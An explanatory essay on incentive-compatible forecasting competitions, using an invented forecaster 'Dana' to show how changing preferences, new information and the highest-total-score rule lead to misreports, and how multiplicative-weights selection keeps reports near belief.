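A forecaster whose weights don't stay proportional will drop her plan under some selection rule, but that proof used a rule no organiser would use. The highest-total-score rule, which most real competitions use, can have the same effect with only two forecasters and three rounds. The example of Dana below is made up and appears in none of the papers. With small changes, it covers three cases: she had no preference when she made her plan, her preference changed, or she learned something her plan couldn't allow for.

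### Dana's options in round 2

Dana has one rival and starts 0.2 points behind on total score. There are three rounds of reports, with selections in rounds 2, 3 and 4. She takes the rival's reports as given, as in the 2021 model of Frongillo and colleagues, and in this example she also knows what they will be.

| Round | Dana's belief | Rival's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
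| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The round-1 event is certain. Both report 1 and get the full score, so Dana is still 0.2 behind. Any other report would widen the gap, so she has no chance of selection in round 2. The example uses a certain event so that she learns nothing from round 1. If she wants something different in round 2 from what she planned in round 1, new information can't be the reason.

In round 2 the rival reports 0.3, which is also what the rival believes. If the event happens, the rival scores 0.51 and Dana scores $1-(1-r)^2$, where $r$ is her report. To take the lead she has to gain more than 0.2, which means

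$$(1-r)^2 < 0.49-0.2 = 0.29, \quad\text{or}\quad r > 1-\sqrt{0.29} \approx 0.461$$

If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores 0.91. Even a perfect report of 0 would then gain Dana only 0.09 on the rival, which isn't enough to take the lead. So she can lead after round 2 only if she reports above 0.461 and the event happens, which she thinks is 30% likely.

In round 3 the rival reports 0.5 and scores 0.75 whether or not the event happens, so Dana can gain at most 0.25 on the rival. If she is still 0.2 behind, her honest report of 0.9 is good enough, since it gains 0.24 and puts her 0.04 ahead if the event happens, which she expects with probability 0.9.

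This gives her two sensible ways to play round 2. She can report 0.3, as the rival does, which keeps the gap at 0.2 whatever happens and gives her a 90% chance of leading after round 3. Or she can gamble by reporting, say, 0.47. If the event happens, she leads by about 0.01 and can keep that lead in round 3 by copying the rival's 0.5. If it doesn't happen, she is 0.33 behind, which is more than she can make up in round 3. The gamble therefore gives her a 30% chance of selection in round 3 and the same chance in round 4.

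Other reports do no better than these two. Assuming that she then makes her best report in round 3, her chances are:

| Report in round 2 | Chance of selection in round 3 | Chance of selection in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.265 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.265 to 0.374 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.374 to 0.461 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Above 0.461 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A compromise such as 0.42 is the worst choice of all. It isn't bold enough to take the lead if the event happens, and it leaves her too far behind if it doesn't. (Reports a little off 0.3 do as well as 0.3 itself, so "honest" here covers everything in the second row.)

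Alice could win only by exaggerating, and Monroe and colleagues credit Lichtendahl and Winkler with first showing, in 2007, that forecasters who want the highest score do this. Dana's misreport looks odd by comparison, because her smallest successful gamble moves her report from 0.3 towards 0.5. The rival already scores so well when the event doesn't happen that Dana can gain 0.2 points only if it does happen, which is the less likely outcome.

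Dana faces a choice between an early chance and a better late one when her deficit is between about 0.16 and 0.25. With a deficit of 0.15, she could report 0.42 in round 2, take the lead if the event happened, and still catch up in round 3 if it didn't. Her chances would be 30% at the first selection and 93% at the second, both higher than with honesty, so she wouldn't have to choose between them. With a deficit above 0.25, honesty in round 2 would leave her too far behind to catch up in round 3.

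### No preference to begin with

Suppose that Dana is a next-round forecaster. In round 1 she puts weight 1 on selection in round 2, where she has no chance, and weight 0 on selection in rounds 3 and 4. The gamble is worth nothing to her, and so is the honest report. If someone asks her in round 1 what she will report in round 2, she can truthfully give any number at all. (She is indifferent about her round-1 report as well. Let her report honestly when nothing is at stake.)

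When round 2 arrives, the selection in round 3 is now the next one. The gamble is worth 0.3 to her and honesty is worth 0, so she gambles. If she happened to write a report of 0.3 into her plan, her decision doesn't match it, but she never preferred that report to the gamble. She wrote it only because the plan had to include some report.

The 2021 definition of an undominated list doesn't constrain such an entry either. The later entries in a next-round forecaster's list can't affect the only selection she values, so they can't make the list dominated. An analyst can fill them in with anything, including the reports she will actually make. If Dana had planned in round 1 to report 0.47 in round 2, the plan would have been optimal in round 1 and still optimal in round 2. But if a forecaster's preferences reverse, none of her optimal plans stays optimal.

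In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) treats indifference as strictly as Lattimore and Hutter did in 2013. If a person is indifferent between two payments on different dates, she has to be indifferent between them whenever she is asked. Next-round Dana fails this requirement because in round 1 she is indifferent between a 30% chance of selection in round 3 and a 90% chance in round 4, but in round 2 she prefers the 30% chance.

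This test works well for the people Halevy has in mind. He states the definitions in terms of indifference for simplicity, and mentions the "natural" assumptions that a larger payment is better than a smaller one on the same date and that an earlier payment is better than a later one. If someone like that is indifferent between two payments, adding a dollar to either one makes her prefer it. So if her point of indifference changes between Monday and Friday, there must be some pair of payments that she ranked one way on Monday and the other way on Friday. But next-round Dana doesn't satisfy these assumptions. In round 1 she doesn't care whether her chance of selection in round 4 is 30% or 90%. She isn't weighing two things she wants against each other, so when her indifference disappears, it doesn't imply that any ranking has reversed.

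We can also see how little her plan contains by giving her a very small interest in the later selections and asking what she would plan then. There are at least two natural ways to give her this interest.

Suppose her weights in round 1 are 1, $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ tiny. The gamble is worth $0.3\varepsilon+0.3\varepsilon=0.6\varepsilon$ and honesty is worth $0.9\varepsilon$, so she plans to be honest. In round 2 her weights are 1 and $\varepsilon$, so she gambles. This forecaster is extremely present-biased, and she really does change her mind.

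If her weights are instead 1, $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2$, the gamble is worth $0.3\varepsilon+0.3\varepsilon^2$ and honesty $0.9\varepsilon^2$, so for small $\varepsilon$ she plans to gamble, and in round 2 she does. She is a geometric forecaster with a very low discount factor, and she keeps to her plan. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, both she and the previous forecaster turn into the next-round forecaster, but only the previous one reverses her preference, and she does so however small $\varepsilon$ is. I think this is why the label is so easy to argue about, and why arguing about it doesn't settle what she will do in round 2, where all three gamble.

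### Weights that change

The two-round forecaster and the present-biased forecaster both have real preferences about round 2 when they make their plans, and both later abandon those plans. Each number below is the sum of Dana's chances of selection in rounds 3 and 4, each multiplied by the weight she gives that round at the time. The present-biased forecaster has $b=0.4$ and no other discount.

| Forecaster | Round-1 value: gamble | Round-1 value: honest | Round-2 value: gamble | Round-2 value: honest |
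|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round | **0.30** | 0 | 0.60 | **0.90** |
| Present-biased | 0.24 | **0.36** | **0.42** | 0.36 |
| Geometric, $\delta=0.4$ | **0.067** | 0.058 | **0.168** | 0.144 |
| Geometric, $\delta=0.9$ | 0.462 | **0.656** | 0.513 | **0.729** |

In round 1, two-round Dana considers selections only up to round 3. Gambling gives her a 30% chance of being selected in that round and honesty gives her none, so she plans to gamble. In round 2, she also counts the final selection, at full weight. Gambling is now worth $0.3+0.3=0.6$ and honesty is worth $0+0.9=0.9$, so she reports her honest forecast of 0.3 instead.

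Present-biased Dana switches in the opposite direction, from planning honesty to gambling. In round 1, the selections in rounds 3 and 4 are both "later", so she gives each a weight of 0.4. Because the weights are equal, she in effect compares 0.9 for honesty with 0.6 for the gamble, and she plans to be honest. In round 2, the round-3 selection is next and gets full weight, while the round-4 selection still gets 0.4. The gamble is now worth $0.3+0.4\times0.3=0.42$ and honesty $0.4\times0.9=0.36$, so she gambles.

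Present-biased Dana gives in to temptation, which is how people often picture time inconsistency. Two-round Dana instead becomes more patient between the plan and the decision, and reports her true belief. An organiser would welcome this change, because holding her to her round-1 plan would make her round-2 report worse.

As a geometric forecaster, Dana keeps to her plan whatever her $\delta$. In round 2, the gamble of misreporting is worth $0.3\delta+0.3\delta^2$ to her and honesty is worth $0.9\delta^2$. She therefore plans to gamble and does so if $\delta<0.5$, and plans to report honestly and does so if $\delta>0.5$. At $\delta=0.5$ she is indifferent both when she plans and when she reports.

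The present-biased forecaster doesn't always break her plan either. With no other discount, she prefers the gamble to honesty in round 2 when $0.3+0.3b>0.9b$, which means $b<0.5$. At $b=0.6$ she plans to be honest and follows through, although her weights still fail the proportionality condition. Adding an ordinary discount makes the reversal slightly more likely in borderline cases. At $b=0.5$ and $\delta=0.9$, she plans to be honest (about 0.36, against 0.26 for the gamble) but then gambles (about 0.44, against 0.41 for honesty).

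Strotz distinguished this kind of reversal from two more ordinary ones, in which a person's tastes change unexpectedly or he learns something new about the future. In the reversal Strotz described, a man discards yesterday's plan because "to-day he is a different person with a new discount function", which is the old function moved forward in time. Strotz had in mind people who resolve to start saving next month or to give up smoking after the weekend. Present-biased Dana makes the same sort of resolution when she decides in round 1 to be honest from round 2 onwards.

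Strotz's own examples mostly have this bias towards the present. The closest economic analogue of the two-round forecaster is a household that doesn't plan very far ahead. In *Short-term planning and the life-cycle consumption puzzle*, Caliendo and Aadland (2004) model a household whose planning horizon is shorter than its life. The horizon moves forward as time passes, so the household keeps making new plans and follows only the beginning of each. They offer this as an explanation of why household consumption first rises and then falls with age. Dana's three reports are likewise the first entries of three different lists.

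This sort of inconsistency can show up only when a person answers the same question on two dates. Halevy makes the point about a well-known finding in psychology, where people prefer a small payment now to a larger one later, but switch to the larger one when the experimenter delays both payments. A person can give both answers on the same day without contradiction, because they answer different questions. In the example, the question is what to report in round 2, and present-biased Dana answers it one way in round 1 and the other way in round 2.

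Halevy also suggests that preferences can shift for a reason unrelated to impatience, which is that people need money at times they didn't foresee. Suppose that Dana values all selections equally in round 1, but a large bill arrives just before round 2, so that the payment for selection in round 3 now matters three times as much to her as the one for round 4. The gamble is now worth $3\times0.3+0.3=1.2$ and honesty 0.9, so she gambles. The 2021 model counts this as a change of weights, because its weights for each round are constants that can't depend on what happens. In everyday terms, it looks more like a response to new information. If she had known in round 1 that a bill might come, and had been free to plan for it, she could have written "gamble if the bill arrives", and nobody would call her inconsistent.

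### Information the plan couldn't use

Dana's plan can also fail when her weights don't change and she always knew what she wanted. Suppose the competition is shortened to two rounds, so that the selection in round 3 is the last, and she cares only about that selection. Her weight on it is the same in rounds 1 and 2, so she meets even the strict equality that Frongillo and colleagues require of consistent preferences.

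Round 2 is the same as before: both forecasters believe 0.3 and the rival reports 0.3. But the event in round 1 is now uncertain. Dana will come out of it either 0.1 ahead or 0.2 behind, and she thinks the two equally likely. (This would happen, for instance, if she started 0.0905 behind, believed 0.5 and reported 0.44, while the rival reported 0.29. With those numbers, no other pair of fixed reports for the two rounds would give her a better chance of winning.)

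A fixed plan has to name one number for round 2 before she knows which of the two it will be. If she names 0.3, she matches the rival and the gap can't change, so she wins whenever she is ahead and loses whenever she is behind. If she names a number above 0.461, she has a 30% chance when she is behind, as before. But she also puts her lead at risk when she is ahead. A lead of 0.1 survives the event's failing to happen only if

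$$0.1+0.09-r^2>0, \quad\text{or}\quad r<\sqrt{0.19}\approx 0.436$$

so no single number both protects the lead and gives her a chance of catching up.

| Plan for round 2 | Chance if 0.1 ahead | Chance if 0.2 behind | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Above 0.461 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 if ahead, above 0.461 if behind | 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The forecaster's best fixed plan is to report 0.3. She follows it if round 1 goes well, but if round 1 goes badly, 0.3 is certain to lose, so she reports something above 0.461 instead. She therefore departs from her plan half the time, even though her goal of winning the final selection hasn't changed.

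Her belief about the round-2 event is still 0.3, as the 2021 assumptions require. But she has now learned the score, and under the highest-total-score rule her best report often depends on it. If the selection rule responds more gradually to scores, she has less to gain from reacting to what she learned.

The third row of the table is a contingent plan, which removes the mismatch. Control engineers call a fixed plan open-loop and a contingent plan closed-loop. A closed-loop plan can't do worse, since it can always specify the same actions whatever happens. Here, waiting for the result of round 1 is worth 15 percentage points to Dana. Strotz gave a similar explanation for why people don't commit themselves in advance more often. He thought they are unsure about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open.

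"Changing one's mind" describes both this case and the earlier ones, so they are easy to confuse. Shefrin (2025), in a survey of how economists deal with changing utility functions, counts two kinds of behaviour as dynamic inconsistency. One is repeatedly putting something off until tomorrow. The other is making contingency plans about which risks to accept, then changing one's mind as the contingencies play out. Fixed-plan Dana doesn't fit the second kind, although her gambling after a bad first round resembles it, because she never had a contingency plan. To fit, she would have to write in round 1, "if I'm 0.2 behind, I'll still report 0.3", mean it, and then gamble when she is 0.2 behind. Present-biased Dana does more or less this in the three-round version.

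An organiser can also keep the information from forecasters instead of allowing for it. In the basic model of *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, everybody reports on every event before the first outcome is known, so no later decision can disagree with a plan. The paper relaxes this assumption because real events resolve one after another. Under one of its two selection rules, the organiser holds a separate lottery for each event, with better odds for more accurate reports, and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Forecasters may see earlier outcomes before they report on later events, as long as the organiser waits for all the reports before drawing the lottery winners. A forecaster would then know how well she had predicted but not how many lotteries she had won, so she couldn't tell whether she was ahead.

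### What the reports alone reveal

An organiser never sees the plans and, in these examples, cannot tell from the reports that a forecaster dropped one. In the three-round version, two-round Dana reports 1, then 0.3, then 0.9, as would a forecaster who values every selection equally. Present-biased Dana gambles in round 2, but so does a geometric forecaster with $\delta=0.4$, who is consistent.

Economists face the same difficulty with spending. *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* considers a household that discounts at a constant rate but values its consumption only over a short horizon. A time-consistent household can behave identically if its discount function falls steeply at first and more gently from the date when the end of life comes within the short-sighted household's horizon. The two can behave differently in other environments, which could tell them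 apart. Similarly, one run of Dana's three-round competition is far too little to distinguish between sets of weights, but if the organiser could change the rival's round-3 report or the initial deficit, and watch many forecasters, some sets would fit the reports better than others.

Asking forecasters for their plans in round 1 would help, but the organiser would have to ask for contingent plans. Otherwise, a forecaster like the final-selection Dana would look inconsistent every time she fell behind. A next-round forecaster's answer would still be uninformative, because she is indifferent between answers.

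If the organiser did know the weights, the cost of each departure would separate the cases. Take the value of the plan by Dana's round-1 weights, and compare it with the value, by the same weights, of what she ends up doing. Next-round Dana loses nothing, since every option was worth 0 to her. Two-round Dana loses the whole 0.30 that her plan was worth. Present-biased Dana gets 0.24 instead of 0.36 and so loses a third. Final-selection Dana gains, because by reacting to the score she raises her overall chance from 0.50 to 0.65. (What a forecaster does if she sees such a loss coming is a separate problem.)

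In the table below, "gamble" means any report above 0.461. The last two rows refer to the two-round version in which only the final selection counts.

| Forecaster | Plan in round 1 for round 2 | Decision in round 2 | Cause of the mismatch | Change in value by round-1 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-round | Any report | Gamble | Indifference when planning | 0 |
| Two-round | Gamble | 0.3 | Changed weights | −0.30 |
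| Present-biased, $b=0.4$ | 0.3 | Gamble | Changed weights | −0.12 |
| Geometric, $\delta<0.5$ | Gamble | Gamble | No mismatch | 0 |
| Geometric, $\delta>0.5$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | No mismatch | 0 |
| Final selection only, fixed plan | 0.3 | 0.3 if ahead, gamble if behind | New information | +0.15 |
| Final selection only, contingent plan | 0.3 if ahead, gamble if behind | As planned | No mismatch | 0 |

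## Analysing the strategy of a forecaster whose preferences change

In game theory, a player's strategy describes what she would do in every situation she might face. If a forecaster keeps to her plans, the contingent plan she makes in round 1 is her strategy. Dana's strategy is harder to specify because she is present-biased. In round 1 she plans to report her belief of 0.3 in round 2, but in round 2 she reports 0.47 to gamble for the lead. An analyst predicting her reports has to decide whether her strategy should include the planned report or the actual one. The analyst also needs to know whether Dana foresees the change, because if she does, she may act on it in round 1.

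### Bound, naive and sophisticated

Economists make one of three assumptions. Dana may be bound to her first plan, for example because the organiser collects all three reports in round 1. If nothing binds her, she may be naive. In each round, she then makes the plan she likes best and expects to follow it, but makes a new one in the next round. Or she may be sophisticated. She then knows how she will value the selections later, works out what she will report as a result, and takes this into account when choosing today's report.

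*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) credits Strotz and the economist Robert Pollak (1968) with setting out the naive and sophisticated assumptions. Its own concept, the perception-perfect strategy, covers both. According to the lecture slides *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a person following such a strategy chooses, in every period, the action that is best by her current preferences, given what she believes she will do later. Naive and sophisticated people can have identical preferences and differ only in that belief.

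The present-biased weights come from another 1968 paper, in which Phelps and Pollak modelled how much one generation cares about the next. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied them to a single person at different dates. He treats a consumer as a series of "selves", each a player in charge for one period, and looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game between them. In such an equilibrium, each self does what is best for her after every possible history, including those that never occur, given how the later selves would respond.

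With a fixed number of rounds, we can find sophisticated Dana's reports by working backwards from the last round. In round 3 only the final selection remains, so she makes the report that gives her the best chance of being selected. In round 2, with $b=0.4$, she prefers the gamble, which gives her a 30% chance in each of the two remaining selections. She values it at 0.42 and honesty at 0.36.

In round 1 she takes that gamble as given. The selection in round 2 is out of reach, so reporting 1 is worth $0.4\times0.3+0.4\times0.3=0.24$ to her. Any lower report would lose points without leading to a better outcome, so she reports 1.

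| Assumption | What Dana expects in round 1 to report in round 2 | What she reports in round 2 | Value she expects in round 1 | Value she gets, by round-1 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Naive | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Sophisticated | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Being bound is thus worth 0.12 to Dana in round 1, measured in units of one certain selection in the next round. Sophisticated Dana would give up as much as that to be bound, while naive Dana would give up nothing, because she expects to be honest anyway. O'Donoghue and Rabin likewise observe, in discussing Christmas savings clubs and alcohol clinics, that only someone who distrusts her later choices wants to restrict them.

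Whether binding Dana makes her better off depends on which of her weights we use. By her round-2 weights, it leaves her worse off by 0.06 (0.36 instead of 0.42). O'Donoghue and Rabin think the natural standard in most situations is how a fully informed person would now want herself to behave in the future. By that standard honesty is better, because it is what Dana wants before round 2.

### When foresight changes the report

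In this example, naive and sophisticated Dana make the same reports, because sophisticated Dana can do nothing in round 1 about the gamble she foresees. She can do something about it if we change the example so that she starts 0.4 points behind instead of 0.2 and the rival reports 0.2 in round 3 instead of 0.5.

In round 2 she now needs a report above 0.7 to take the lead, and again this works only if the event happens. If it doesn't, she falls too far behind to recover. If she honestly reports 0.3, she stays 0.4 behind, and an honest 0.9 in round 3 gains her 0.63 if that event happens. Her chances of leading after rounds 2 and 3 are therefore the same as before: 0.30 and 0.30 if she gambles, 0 and 0.90 if she is honest. Naive Dana reports 1 in round 1, planning to be honest in round 2, but gambles when round 2 comes.

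Sophisticated Dana does best to report 0.6 for the round-1 event, although she is certain that it will happen. This costs her 0.16 points and leaves her 0.56 behind. The most she can gain on the rival in round 2 is 0.49, so she can no longer take the lead in that round and has no reason to gamble. She reports 0.3, then 0.9, and wins the final selection with probability 0.9. By her round-1 weights this is worth 0.36, the same as being bound. (Any round-1 report between about 0.52 and 0.70 has this effect. A higher one leaves the gamble open, and a lower one puts her too far behind for an honest 0.9 to win.)

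A forecaster with proportional weights would never strictly gain by deliberately losing points here. If she prefers honesty in round 2, she can be honest without the handicap, and if she prefers to gamble, the handicap prevents it. O'Donoghue and Rabin similarly show that behaviour can reveal changing preferences even when nobody offers the person a way to commit herself. An organiser who saw only the 0.6 would probably conclude that Dana was badly informed about an easy event.

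Dana can predict her later choice without foreseeing her later preferences exactly. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention people who know they will be present-biased but underestimate how strongly. Dana gambles in round 2 whenever $b$ is below 0.5. If her true $b$ is 0.4 and she expects it to be 0.45, she correctly predicts the gamble and handicaps herself. If she expects 0.55, she behaves like naive Dana.

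Foresight can also make a forecaster worse off. Suppose she can make one bold report in any of four rounds, and the report gives her a chance of selection only in the following round. The chance is 0.22 if she is bold in round 1, 0.40 in round 2, 0.50 in round 3 and 0.90 in round 4. She has $b=0.5$ and no other discount.

If she is naive, she waits in round 1 because she expects to hold out for the 0.90, which is worth 0.45 to her now. She waits again in round 2, since 0.45 is more than 0.40. In round 3 she takes the 0.50.

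If she is sophisticated, she knows she will give in at round 3. Waiting in round 2 is then worth only half of 0.50, so she would take the 0.40 there. She foresees this too, so in round 1 she compares 0.22 with half of 0.40 and takes the 0.22. Even by her round-1 weights, this is worse than the 0.25 that the naive forecaster gets, and both are well below the 0.45 she would get if she were bound to wait.

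O'Donoghue and Rabin find this pattern for activities with an immediate reward and a delayed cost. In their model, a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences. When the cost comes first, as with writing a paper, sophistication helps, because a naive person keeps putting the work off in the belief that she will do it tomorrow. The cost also comes first for a forecaster who has to give up some of her chance in the next selection to improve a later one. So an analyst can't tell from a forecaster's weights alone whether foresight will help her, because that also depends on what the selection rule offers and when.

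### One plan per round

Frongillo and colleagues don't assume that the forecaster is either naive or sophisticated. They test each of her lists using only the weights she has when she writes it, and judge her honesty only by the reports she makes. A selection rule is $\gamma$-approximately truthful if every undominated strategy leads to reports within $\gamma$ of her beliefs.

For Dana in the original example, the list from round 1 is 1, 0.3, 0.9 and the list from round 2 is 0.47, 0.5. She reported 0.47 in round 2 with a belief of 0.3, so any $\gamma$ that covers her must be at least 0.17. Neither her earlier plan to report 0.3 in that round nor her abandoning it affects this bound. Ignoring the plan seems right for an organiser, who uses the reports and never sees the plans.

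If a forecaster's preferences are consistent, her later lists of planned reports can repeat the end of the first one. Three numbers then describe her strategy instead of six, and a single payoff ranks all her possible lists, so the analyst can treat the competition as a game in which everyone submits a complete list at the start. If her preferences aren't consistent, each round needs its own ranking, and a list that was undominated in round 1 may end with reports that are dominated under the round 2 weights.

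The argument for honesty doesn't need the naive assumption that the forecaster expects to keep to her plan, even though she writes a new list every round as if she could fix her later reports now. If the current report on any list is too far from her belief, she gains by moving it closer and leaving the later reports unchanged. This holds whether or not she will actually make those later reports, so the argument also covers a forecaster who correctly predicts that she will abandon her plan, as long as what she reports later doesn't depend on what she does now. The analysis therefore doesn't have to specify how well she knows herself, which is a considerable advantage when the weights can be almost anything.

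In the handicap example, a calculation with fixed lists misses Dana's reason to throw points away in round 1, because her round-2 report depends on the score. The lists 1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 are both worth 0.36 to her in round 1. But if she reports 1, she will be 0.4 behind and will gamble in round 2, so reporting 1 is worth only 0.24. If she reports 0.6, she will be 0.56 behind and will report 0.3 in round 2, so reporting 0.6 is worth 0.36.

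How much this matters depends on the selection rule. Her handicap works because, under the highest-total-score rule, the gamble stops being possible at a deficit of exactly 0.49. With multiplicative weights and a small $\eta$, her later reports stay close to her beliefs whatever the score, so she gains little by steering them. In the last round she has no later report to steer, so the 2021 argument applies unchanged. For earlier rounds, a full proof would have to add up the small effects of each report on all the later ones.

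### Rivals who react

Frongillo and colleagues base their conjecture about contingent plans on "the robustness of the dominated-strategies approach". Whether forecasters would still be approximately truthful under such plans depends on who is allowed to react and what they can react to.

Letting a forecaster's own plan depend on past outcomes seems harmless, because if the plan included, after some outcome, a report far from her belief, she could improve the plan by changing only that report.

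Rivals' reactions are more of a problem, because a report is dominated only if some alternative beats it whatever the rivals do. The more the rivals can do, the fewer reports are dominated. The following example, which is not from the literature, shows how this can make the result fail.

Suppose there are two rounds of reports and the organiser uses multiplicative weights with $\eta=0.05$. With fixed plans, any report more than $4\eta=0.2$ from belief is then dominated. Dana is level with her only rival and cares only about the final selection. She gives the round-1 event a probability of 0.5 and is certain that the round-2 event will happen. The rival reports 0.5 in round 1. In round 2 the rival reports 0 if Dana reported exactly 0.9 in round 1, and 1 otherwise.

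| Dana's report in round 1 | Her lead at the end if the round-1 event happens | Her lead if it doesn't | Chance of final selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 1.24 | 0.44 | 0.510 |

No other round-1 report gives her more than 0.5, so 0.9 is her unique best reply to this rival. It therefore can't be dominated, although it is 0.4 away from her belief. This makes the conjecture false if rivals may use any contingent plan and "dominated" keeps its 2021 meaning. The failure doesn't come from changing preferences, since Dana wants the same thing in both rounds. The counterexample wouldn't apply to a next-round forecaster, because rivals can't react to her report before the only selection she cares about.

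If the rival in the example also thinks that the round-2 event is likely, reporting 0 is itself a dominated choice. An analyst could repair the result by first ruling out every forecaster's dominated reports in the last round and then working backwards. The rival's last report would have to stay near the rival's own belief, so the rival could reward Dana much less. But this repair requires a stronger assumption than the 2021 one, because Dana must trust that her rivals avoid dominated reports too. The small rewards that remain might also add up over many rounds, so the repaired version would need its own proof.

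### Collecting reports early

The organiser could instead remove the disagreement between plan and decision by collecting every report before round 1. Present-biased Dana would then submit 1, 0.3 and 0.9, and nobody would need to know whether she is naive or sophisticated. This works only if she can't change her reports later. In round 2 she prefers the gamble by 0.06, so she would pay any fee below 0.06 to change her report.

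Laibson raises this problem for contracts that force a person to save. Tomorrow's self will want to renegotiate, and if the last period is known, the contract unravels backwards from the end. He adds that US courts generally don't enforce penalties meant only to compel performance. An organiser has an easier task than a bank in this respect, because it can refuse late changes without imposing a penalty.

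Early collection would be a mistake for two-round Dana, because it would lock in the gamble that she plans but would otherwise drop later. If early submission were optional and she were sophisticated, she would give up as much as 0.30 to submit early, more than present-biased Dana would. An organiser who offers the option therefore can't assume that the people who take it want to commit to honest reports.

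In the 2021 model, early collection loses no information about the events because beliefs never change, but real forecasters update their beliefs as news arrives. Suppose that Dana's belief of 0.3 would move to either 0.1 or 0.5 by round 2, with equal probability. An honest report of 0.3 collected early would then have an expected score 0.04 lower than an honest report made in round 2, because the loss is the square of the 0.2 by which her belief would move. The gamble in the original example has an expected loss of about 0.03, the square of the 0.17 between 0.47 and her belief. If the news matters this much, the organiser gets better forecasts by waiting and accepting the gamble.

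A shorter delay is enough for a present-biased forecaster. In Laibson's model, consumers must decide to sell an asset one period before they receive the money, which partly protects them from their own impatience. An organiser could similarly ask for each report one round early. When Dana submits her round-2 report in round 1, it can affect only the selections in rounds 3 and 4, which both still carry the extra reduction $b$. More generally, the selections that an early report can affect have weights $b\delta$, $b\delta^2$ and so on, which are proportional to geometric weights. Dana therefore chooses every report as a geometric forecaster would, and each report misses only one round of news.

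A next-round forecaster who has to submit one round early can't affect the one selection she cares about, so she loses her reason to gamble. She has no reason to be honest either, but a very small payment based on the quadratic score would give her one.

### Judging a single prediction

Changing weights can cause trouble only if there are at least two selections to trade off. Deb, Pai and Said (2017), in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, study a case with only one selection. An employer wants to hire a forecaster only if he is good, but the forecaster wants the job either way. Before an event such as an election, the forecaster privately receives a series of noisy signals about the outcome, which are more accurate if he is good. He reports as the signals arrive and may lie. After the event, the employer decides whether to hire him, using a rule announced in advance.

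If the employer could see the forecaster's signals, she would use both their accuracy and their consistency, since a good forecaster's signals disagree with each other less often. She can't use consistency when he reports the signals himself, because anybody can repeat the same answer. Deb and colleagues show that the best rule without randomisation uses just one prediction. The employer picks a date, asks which outcome he expects, and hires him if and only if he is right. He then has no reason to name an outcome other than the one he thinks more likely.

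The date matters because good and weak forecasters both learn. Suppose a good forecaster's signals are right 80% of the time, a weak forecaster's are right 60% of the time, and each predicts whatever most of his signals indicate.

| Signals received | Good forecaster is right | Weak forecaster is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 points |
| 5 | 94.2% | 68.3% | 26.0 points |
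| 9 | 98.0% | 73.3% | 24.7 points |

After one signal, the good forecaster hasn't yet had time to become more accurate than the weak one, and by the ninth the weak one is catching up. The employer does best to ask for a prediction after about five signals and ignore any later ones, even though they would be more accurate.

Under this arrangement, a forecaster's earlier and later preferences can't conflict, even if her weights change. There is only one selection, and under the 2021 model she must always value some future selection, so she values this one in every round. A competition with many scored events and a single pick at the end would prevent the conflict too. Using a single prediction also removes the running score, so she can't fall behind and start to gamble.

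However, the result depends on assumptions that don't fit Dana's competition. The model has only one forecaster, so its rule, "hire him if he is right", doesn't cover the case where Dana and a rival are both right. The employer also makes one decision after one event, whereas Dana's organiser selects someone every round. Deb and colleagues say the key assumption is that the public outcome has only two possible values. They find that the employer doesn't need to be able to commit to the rule, but that randomised hiring does better when the forecaster has enough periods to learn.

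The employer also learns only which outcome the forecaster considers more likely. Forecasters who assign it probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same answer, so the rule is of little use to an organiser who wants probabilities. It is also a poor test of skill in the example above, where more than two-thirds of weak forecasters would still get the job.

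## Selection rules that keep every report close to belief

Under the highest-total-score rule, some versions of Dana reported 0.3 in round 2 and others reported 0.47, though they differed only in their round weights. An organiser never sees those weights, so it would be useful to have a selection rule under which they hardly matter. Frongillo and colleagues proved that multiplicative weights is such a rule when $\eta$ is small. Any report more than $4\eta$ from belief is then dominated, whatever the forecaster's round weights, even if they change. With $\eta=0.005$, someone who believes 0.3 will report between 0.28 and 0.32.

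In their lecture slides *How (Not) to Run a Forecasting Competition*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2022) blame the failure of the highest-total-score rule on its sensitivity, since a small change in a report can change the winner. Under this rule, when Dana raises her round-2 report from 0.46 to 0.47, her chance of selection in round 3 rises from 0 to 30%. Under multiplicative weights with $\eta=0.1$, the same change lowers her chance by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

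Follow-the-regularised-leader is the general class of rules that reduce sensitivity in this way. The organiser chooses the selection probabilities that maximise $\eta$ times the selected forecaster's expected total score, minus a penalty for concentrating the probabilities on a few people. Multiplicative weights uses the penalty $\sum_i \pi_i\log\pi_i$. Without a penalty, the method becomes the highest-total-score rule.

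### One report, with everything else fixed

Take a forecaster's report for one round. Hold fixed her other reports, everyone else's reports and the outcomes of all the other events. Let $\pi$ be her chance of selection in some later round. Under multiplicative weights, extra score raises $\pi$ at the rate

$$\eta\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

per point. One event changes anybody's total by at most one point, so when $\eta$ is small this rate hardly varies. Her chance is then nearly a straight-line function of her score, which is why honesty comes close to being her best report.

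The line bends slightly, so a point of score can be worth more to her after one outcome than after the other. Write $v_1$ for the value of $\pi(1-\pi)$ if the event happens and $v_0$ for its value if it doesn't. Raising her report $r$ a little improves her score at the rate $2(1-r)$ if the event happens and worsens it at the rate $2r$ if it doesn't. At her best report, the expected gain and loss balance:

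$$p\,v_1(1-r)=(1-p)\,v_0\,r \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{v_1}{v_0}$$

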